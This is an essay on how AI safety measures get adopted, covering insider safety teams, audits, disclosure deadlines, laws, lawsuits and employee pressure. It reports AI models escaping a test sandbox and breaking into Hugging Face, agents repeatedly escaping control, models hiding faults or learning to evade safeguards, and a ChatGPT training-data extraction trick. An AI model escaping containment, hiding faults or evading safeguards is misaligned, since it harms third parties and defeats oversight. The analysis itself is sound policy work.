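Several readers of *Ten people on the inside* thought it greatly overestimated what such employees could do. Shlegeris had imagined them with 3% of the company's compute. The commenter who had persuaded him to choose that figure explained that a naive estimate would give ten people among 1,000 researchers 1%, but that they could get more because the company would have other reasons to support some of their projects, such as monitoring how staff use AI. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also started from 1% but guessed 0.3%, because safety teams need less compute than teams that train models and the company would value their results less.

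The spending figures support Shah's view. Anthropic, which has the best grades in the AI Safety Index, appears to give safety 3 or 4% of its compute, and a careless company would hardly match that for the sake of ten employees. But Shah also thought people could do useful safety work with 0.3%. That share of Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $30 million.

Shah's main objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" a safety team can do without making anyone's work harder. He later allowed that the team could review records of the company's internal AI use after the fact, which would disturb people only a little. Shlegeris replied that Google's systems are more complicated than most, but accepted that at least some of the team's ten members would need drive and political skill unusual among safety researchers. Shah saw no reason to assume that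 a careless company would have such people.

Other commenters described how the company could shut the ten out. It might keep teams from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or let AI do so much of the work that a small trusted circle could run the most dangerous project in secret. Shah thought the lack of information sharing needed no deliberate decision, because information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people.

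In an interview with Robert Wiblin in December 2025, Shah gave a similar account of companies that do care. A model like Gemini has to meet perhaps 100 requirements, from following instructions to running quickly, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage any of the others. A company can therefore make only a few safety changes to it at a time, though filters outside the model are much easier to change. Shah recommends that outsiders treat companies as apathetic, even though he thinks they care, and tell them exactly what to do and why it won't harm anything else.

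If Shah is right, a finished and tested component is more useful to a busy company than another good idea. His own team increasingly needs people who will put an obvious safeguard into the product, and has less need for people who want to find the ideal one and write a paper about it. He also said that company safety teams probably do the most to make AI safer on a technical level. He runs one, so he may overrate them, but company staff did produce most of the safety research that companies have used.

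How much a concerned employee helps also depends on how many the company already has. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable safeguards in place. If a team's effect grew with the square root of its size, ten more people would add almost four times as much to a team of ten as to a team of 200. But *Have we already lost?* (2026) observes that the safety community has largely concentrated its investment in Anthropic. That makes sense for research that other companies can import, but many of these people are in the wrong place to get safeguards used at careless companies. They may not have a choice if those companies won't hire them.

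### Could research put the reckless companies ahead?

Safety research might increase the danger if only careful companies use it and it slows them down. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, where "P(doom)" means the probability of an AI catastrophe, builds this argument on four premises:

- Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
- Careful companies improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones, because safety work uses compute and a failed test can mean retraining a model.
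- Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong regulation, careful companies adopt more of the safety measures that outsiders propose.

If all four hold, good safety research combined with weak regulation gradually puts the reckless companies in the lead. The post argues that this is worse than weak research with weak regulation, where the careful companies would have fewer extra safeguards to slow them and could still compete for first place. It favours strong research that governments make every company apply, so it calls for more money for lobbying and policy work, if possible without cutting research.

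An example with invented numbers shows how the harm could arise. Suppose a careful and a reckless company are equally likely to lead, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one leads and 30% if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 20%. Researchers then produce safeguards that only the careful company adopts. The safeguards cut its risk to 6% but slow it so much that its chance of leading falls to 35%, which raises the overall risk to 21.6%. With these numbers, the research does harm if it pushes the careful company's chance of leading below about 42%. But if the reckless company adopts just enough of the research to cut its own risk from 30% to 27%, the overall risk falls to slightly less than 20%, so the research does a little good.

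The post itself raises that possibility and several others. Investors or business customers might prefer safer companies, reckless companies might suffer failures that set them back, and better research might make safety testing cheaper. According to the post, investors probably do not care much, since they have not pushed for stronger safety rules, and a misaligned model might hide its faults until it is too late.

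The premise that care slows a company down is the weakest, as the post admits. It observes that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite different attitudes to safety, which is evidence against a large effect so far. Companies can also make safeguards cheaper, as Anthropic did with its weapons classifiers. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* adds that a developer can reserve its most expensive checks for the few actions that could do great harm. If a check makes an action 100 times as expensive but applies to one action in 1,000, the whole system becomes only about 10% more expensive.

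The evidence for uneven adoption is better. *Have we already lost?* notes that many of the safety frameworks that followed Anthropic's were substantially less strict. But Anthropic later loosened its own, citing less careful rivals, so a careful company may drop an expensive safeguard before it falls far behind. In that case the research wouldn't give reckless companies the lead, but it wouldn't protect anyone either. The argument is therefore a good reason to pair expensive safeguards with efforts to make them compulsory, but a much weaker reason to oppose research that makes safeguards cheaper.

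### Safety teams as advertising

Some critics think that safety staff mostly help a company's image. In their view, a respected safety team attracts idealistic engineers and lets the company tell legislators that it doesn't need stricter rules, even if the team can't stop anything. In the comments on Shlegeris's post, a former OpenAI employee wrote that many policies safety advocates had pushed, including some of the commenter's own, were "mostly kayfabe", a wrestling term for keeping up a pretence. The commenter thought these policies had some value as costly signals but did little to make AI safer directly.

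Suppose a safety team cuts its company's risk by 3%, and a law would cut it by 30%. The team does more harm than good if the team's reputation lowers the chance of the law by more than 10 percentage points. Nobody has measured this effect. It is probably larger for a famous researcher who appears in the company's announcements than for an engineer who quietly fixes its monitoring software.

Defenders of these jobs reply that even staff without authority learn what the company is doing. They can put warnings in writing, influence colleagues informally and tell the public if something goes badly wrong, and they will already be there if the leadership changes. Most of these benefits depend on employees being willing to object. Someone who takes such a job could decide beforehand what would make them speak out or leave, because it is easy to keep postponing that decision after joining.

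The risk that a company wants safety research only for show also affects which research is worth doing. Shlegeris prefers techniques that still work when a company isn't sincere about them, and whose effect outsiders can check. Research meant to prove that AI is dangerous may be hard to do at a careless company, because its managers can prevent publication or stop the work. Outsiders can publish freely, but the company may not believe results from models other than its own.

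### Do cheap measures lower the standard?

Companies may also come to treat a list of cheap measures as all that anyone can reasonably ask of them. A developer that adopts measure Y can truthfully announce that it follows the researchers' advice, even though it still poses 92% of its original risk.

Shlegeris worries that he has made a related mistake. Taking the companies' point of view taught him to make practical suggestions, but he thinks it also led him to spend too much time on what people with little influence can do, and too little on how to get companies to make major changes in their behaviour. By June 2026 he was "less into" the plan built around a few insiders and more interested in getting companies to make larger sacrifices. He still thought it reasonably likely that a few employees using techniques that need few resources would be an important source of safety.

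Researchers can reduce this danger by publishing the remaining risk along with the improvement. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of an escape from 10% to 9%, and a proper safety case would require less than 1%. A paper that gives all three figures makes it harder for the company to present the safeguard as sufficient.

A standard for how much risk may remain also lasts longer than a list of techniques. Shah opposes firm commitments to particular actions because the best advice changes. Two or three years before his interview, many people wanted to include alignment research in models' training data so that AI could help with that research. By December 2025 the prevailing view was closer to the opposite, partly because a misaligned model could learn from the research how to evade its safeguards.

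But a legal limit on risk relies on an estimate of the remaining risk, and a company under pressure can produce a reassuringly low one. Shlegeris expects developers to impose perhaps a 10 or 20% annual risk of AI takeover, far more than any regulator would knowingly allow. If a company reported that it met a legal limit, he would almost certainly suspect the estimate before he thought the limit too generous. A law that requires a particular safeguard is easier to check, but legislators have to choose the safeguard in advance, and companies can lobby to weaken the requirement.

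## Does outside pressure move a company that is unwilling?

A company that would not otherwise adopt a safeguard may do so if refusing would cause it more trouble than complying. People outside the company try to create that trouble through publicity, customers, courts or law. In Shlegeris's model, they raise the pressure on the company, whereas a few worried employees mostly make the safeguard less inconvenient. But companies change their products for many reasons, so it is hard to know whether a campaign caused a change that followed it. The best evidence comes from face analysis, where researchers could compare companies that an audit had named with companies it had not.

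### Naming companies in an audit

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classify people in photographs as men or women. The programs misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. The researchers warned the companies privately in December and named them publicly the following February. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

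| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Gender Shades tested how accurately facial analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii classified people's gender, and published the results under the companies' names. Their average error rate for darker-skinned women later fell from 30% to 7.5%. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not tested, averaged 27% in the follow-up, close to where the named companies had started. IBM released its new version 66 days after being privately warned of the results, and Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days.

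Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the audit, so the two weren't a random sample. Kairos's founder wrote that the issue resonated with him personally, but his product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. He may have cared a lot but had too few engineers, since Kairos was much smaller than the other companies.

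Amazon also released an updated version after the second audit named it, which makes it more likely that the audits caused the improvements. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them. It warned that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. The American standards agency NIST tested 189 programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Black and Asian faces as for white ones.

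The companies changed their products, not just their paperwork. They could not have trained their programs on the test photographs, because they hadn't seen them. But IBM exaggerated its success. In its own version of the test, it counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence, and so reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. The auditors' figure was 17%.

These repairs also made the products better. Overall error fell by 6 to 8 percentage points at the named companies, which presumably pleased their customers. The audit is therefore good evidence that publicity can make a company give a neglected improvement higher priority, but much weaker evidence that it could make a developer delay its best model. As a side effect, IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

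The companies made bigger concessions in June 2020. IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon stopped selling its software to police for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to them until Congress passed a law regulating the technology. Campaigners had been citing the audits for two years, but the audits alone had not been enough to make the companies turn down customers. The companies acted during mass protests against racism and police violence.

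Twitter gave up a feature with less resistance. Outside researchers and Twitter's own staff both confirmed that its software for cropping pictures favoured white faces. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the company acknowledged this and stopped using the software for most previews. In November 2022, Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, dismissed the staff who had studied the problem, which left the company less able to find further problems.

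The AI Safety Index also names several rivals at once, but an outsider with a customer's access can't retest most of what it grades.

### Deadlines for repairing software

Security researchers put pressure on companies more routinely, by setting deadlines for publishing software flaws. In the 1990s many of them reported flaws to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre kept each flaw secret until the software's maker had a repair. Some makers took very long or did nothing, and frustrated researchers began posting the details on public mailing lists, where attackers could also read them. As a compromise, CERT/CC decided in 2000 that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a repair was ready. Since 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given makers 90 days.

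*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment if the flaw had been disclosed. For example, a company with a 1% chance each day of repairing a secret flaw would have a 26% chance of repairing it within 30 days. If the flaw were public, the daily chance would be about 2.5% and the 30-day chance about 53%. Disclosure was not random, so some of the difference could come from which flaws became public.

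Between 2019 and 2021, Google's Project Zero reported 376 flaws to software makers under a standing threat to publish them after a deadline, and the makers repaired 93% of them. The average repair time fell from about 80 days to 52 over that period. Project Zero had no comparison group, and companies were getting better at updating software anyway. But the makers included Google's competitors, so a wish to please Google is unlikely to explain the high repair rate.

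Not all of these repairs lasted. Maddie Stone of Project Zero examined 24 previously unknown flaws that attackers used in 2020, and found that six were close variants of flaws that companies had already patched. A company can meet a deadline by fixing only the reported flaw, so it may not look for similar ones nearby.

Publishing can also do harm. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports their finding that publishing working attack code before a repair existed gave criminals a head start and did not make companies more urgent about fixing the problem. This doesn't directly contradict Arora and colleagues, who measured how quickly software makers wrote repairs. The Kenna study looked at the security of the companies that use the software, and at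 attack code in particular. A researcher can announce that a flaw exists without publishing instructions for exploiting it.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

Researchers have tried the same approach on AI models. In 2023 a group from Google DeepMind and several universities found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever eventually made it print text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. ChatGPT soon began to warn users that such requests might break its rules. This stopped the trick but, as the researchers had warned, left the memorised text in the model.

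An AI developer often can't fix a flaw by finding and replacing the faulty lines of code, as a programmer usually can. Nobody can point to the part of a model that makes it obey a disguised request for a weapon, so the developer has to retrain the model or add a filter, and both can make it worse at ordinary tasks. A trick that works on one model often works on rival models too, so publishing it can expose companies that had no warning.

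*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a reporting system with these differences in mind. Researchers would use a standard form, developers would promise not to punish people who test in good faith, and a central body would pass each report to every company whose models might share the flaw. This would give outsiders a way to reach developers, but a fixed deadline would be harder to defend for a flaw that nobody knows how to repair.

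Developers have set up reward programmes on their own terms. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to anyone who could reliably get round its safeguards against biological weapons, and required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. There are good reasons not to publish a method for getting weapons advice. But a deadline puts pressure on a company because the researcher can threaten to publish, and a researcher who has signed such an agreement can't. If the company ignores the report, the public may never learn about it.

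### What the new laws require

Legal duties can cover conduct that customers cannot test. Most leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the EU's code of practice in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which must show compliance in some other way.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is about what Anthropic spends on compute every 15 minutes. Soon after the law took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied the accusation.

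That fine is probably too small to change a launch date by itself, although a company would also dislike the publicity. The rule may make the documents vaguer, since a company's lawyers will prefer vague promises if it can be fined only for breaking precise ones.

Both laws have produced more documents that the public or officials can read. Neither requires developers to publish which launches they delayed or which models they changed, so it is much harder to tell what happened inside the companies. Safety frameworks spread in 2025, which fits the view that the laws worked, but many of the companies had already promised governments a framework in 2024.

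California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. But as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains, this covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, days after Hugging Face had announced it.

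KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model escaped its test environment. The others may have had no escapes, or may not have disclosed them. A law with a lower threshold would have let California find out which was true. Scott Wiener told KQED that he still thought his law was strong, but that the work wasn't finished.

### California's case against OpenAI

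On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. No court has ruled on these claims, but some of the facts are not in dispute because OpenAI disclosed them.

| Claim | Where it stands |
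|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test | OpenAI disclosed this in July |
| OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking for the test | OpenAI said so, to measure their full ability |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack | Allegation |
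| OpenAI misled customers and the public about how closely it supervised its tests | Allegation |
| The attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety | Allegation |
| OpenAI has obstructed the state's investigation | Allegation; OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively |

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major developer has identified. That may be true, but it isn't much of a defence if OpenAI could have contained its models better. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that took over a server could both count as a loss of control.

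The suit can't have caused OpenAI's pause in training, which came more than three months earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had said by 30 July that the break-in forced the company to pause. A group of states wrote to OpenAI in early August to demand transparency, and in mid-August OpenAI announced that it would slow development while it overhauled its research systems. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. The states' letter may have influenced the overhaul, and so may the company's plans to go public, which Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) mentions. The order of events suggests that the break-in mattered most, though fear of a lawsuit can affect a company well before anyone files one.

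Lawsuits over chatbots and young people offer clearer evidence that litigation can change a product. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, and within about five weeks the company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, faced several similar suits and announced in October that it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations. The ban is the more impressive change because it gave up part of the company's audience. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the changes can't be credited to the suits alone. Suits like these also depend on identifiable victims whose families can sue, so they can't be brought over a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

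California's case could make developers less open. One of the most damaging figures in the complaint, 80 incidents, came from OpenAI's own count, and another developer's lawyers might conclude that not counting is safer. The California Attorney General also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. A rule requiring every developer to record and report such incidents would help, because a company could no longer protect itself by not counting them.

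### Employees

Employees are hard to replace, and they know what their company is doing. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, staff of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The page lists 1,171 signatories. Three former OpenAI employees say 394 of them, about a third, are from OpenAI. The signatories warned that AI might start to improve faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the American government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" AI that automates its own development.

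The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who works on policy at the AI Policy Network and had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause, only the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, so the letter was not much of a threat to company leaders. It is better understood as joint lobbying by people who run AI companies and people who work for them, and it required no sacrifice from either group.

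OpenAI responded similarly. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the government. In the autumn, Amodei and Altman both published proposals for limits. The letter may have made it easier for them to speak, since each could see that rivals' staff agreed, but both had already been moving in that direction. None of the companies made a binding promise to slow down because of the letter.

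Staff have achieved more with narrower demands on their own employer. At OpenAI, Greg Brockman withdrew his donation to Leading the Future after employees protested. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe the politics inside the company. The protest succeeded, but the donation was easy to reverse and unrelated to how OpenAI trains its models, so it did not test whether staff could stop a launch.

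Google's employees once won a larger concession. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from American military drones, and around a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its principles in February 2025. By then competition for military contracts had grown, and the company had much more to lose by keeping the promise.

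Pressure from staff can also provoke a reaction. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and were suspected of sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation without following the proper procedure. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

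Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had acted within the working norms of the time. They said the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or to work with outside experts as they used to. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

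Outsiders can't tell from this who is right about the rules. A company has to protect some secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule for a good reason. Either way, if other staff can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator might lose them their jobs, many will stop having them. At the end of October, 20 Democratic members of Congress asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

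### When cooperation achieves more

Some researchers would rather help companies than pressure them, and they have a good case. Most of the safety research that developers use came from their own staff or from people they trusted. Outsiders also learned more about the Hugging Face break-in through cooperation than through compulsion. METR investigated with help from OpenAI, where Korbak was its technical contact. California used subpoenas and, by its own account, received hardly anything new.

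Public criticism can put that kind of access at risk. Suppose a research group with access to a company's models finds five flaws a year, and the company quietly repairs 40% of them, or two a year. Publishing one flaw would raise its chance of repair from 40% to 90%, an expected gain of 0.5 repairs. If publishing also carries a 30% chance that the company cuts the group off for a year, the expected loss is 0.6 repairs. With these invented numbers, the group should keep quiet about an ordinary flaw but publish one twice as serious. A company can exploit this reasoning by making access so valuable that researchers never judge a flaw serious enough to publish.

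Researchers can also combine cooperation with pressure by warning a company privately before they publish. Buolamwini and Gebru gave companies nearly two months' notice before naming them, and Project Zero gives software makers three months. A willing company can use the time and the technical details to repair the problem quietly, or at least prepare a response, while the deadline gives an unwilling company a reason to act. Researchers can therefore use this approach without knowing whether the company cares.

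This worked for face analysis because the auditors did not need the companies' cooperation. They paid for the same access as any customer, and the companies could not easily shut them out without turning away business. The Hugging Face attack began in a private test inside OpenAI that no customer could have seen. Outsiders who want to put pressure on a developer over what happens in private depend on employees who are willing to talk, a legal right to the records, or an accident that somebody outside the company notices.
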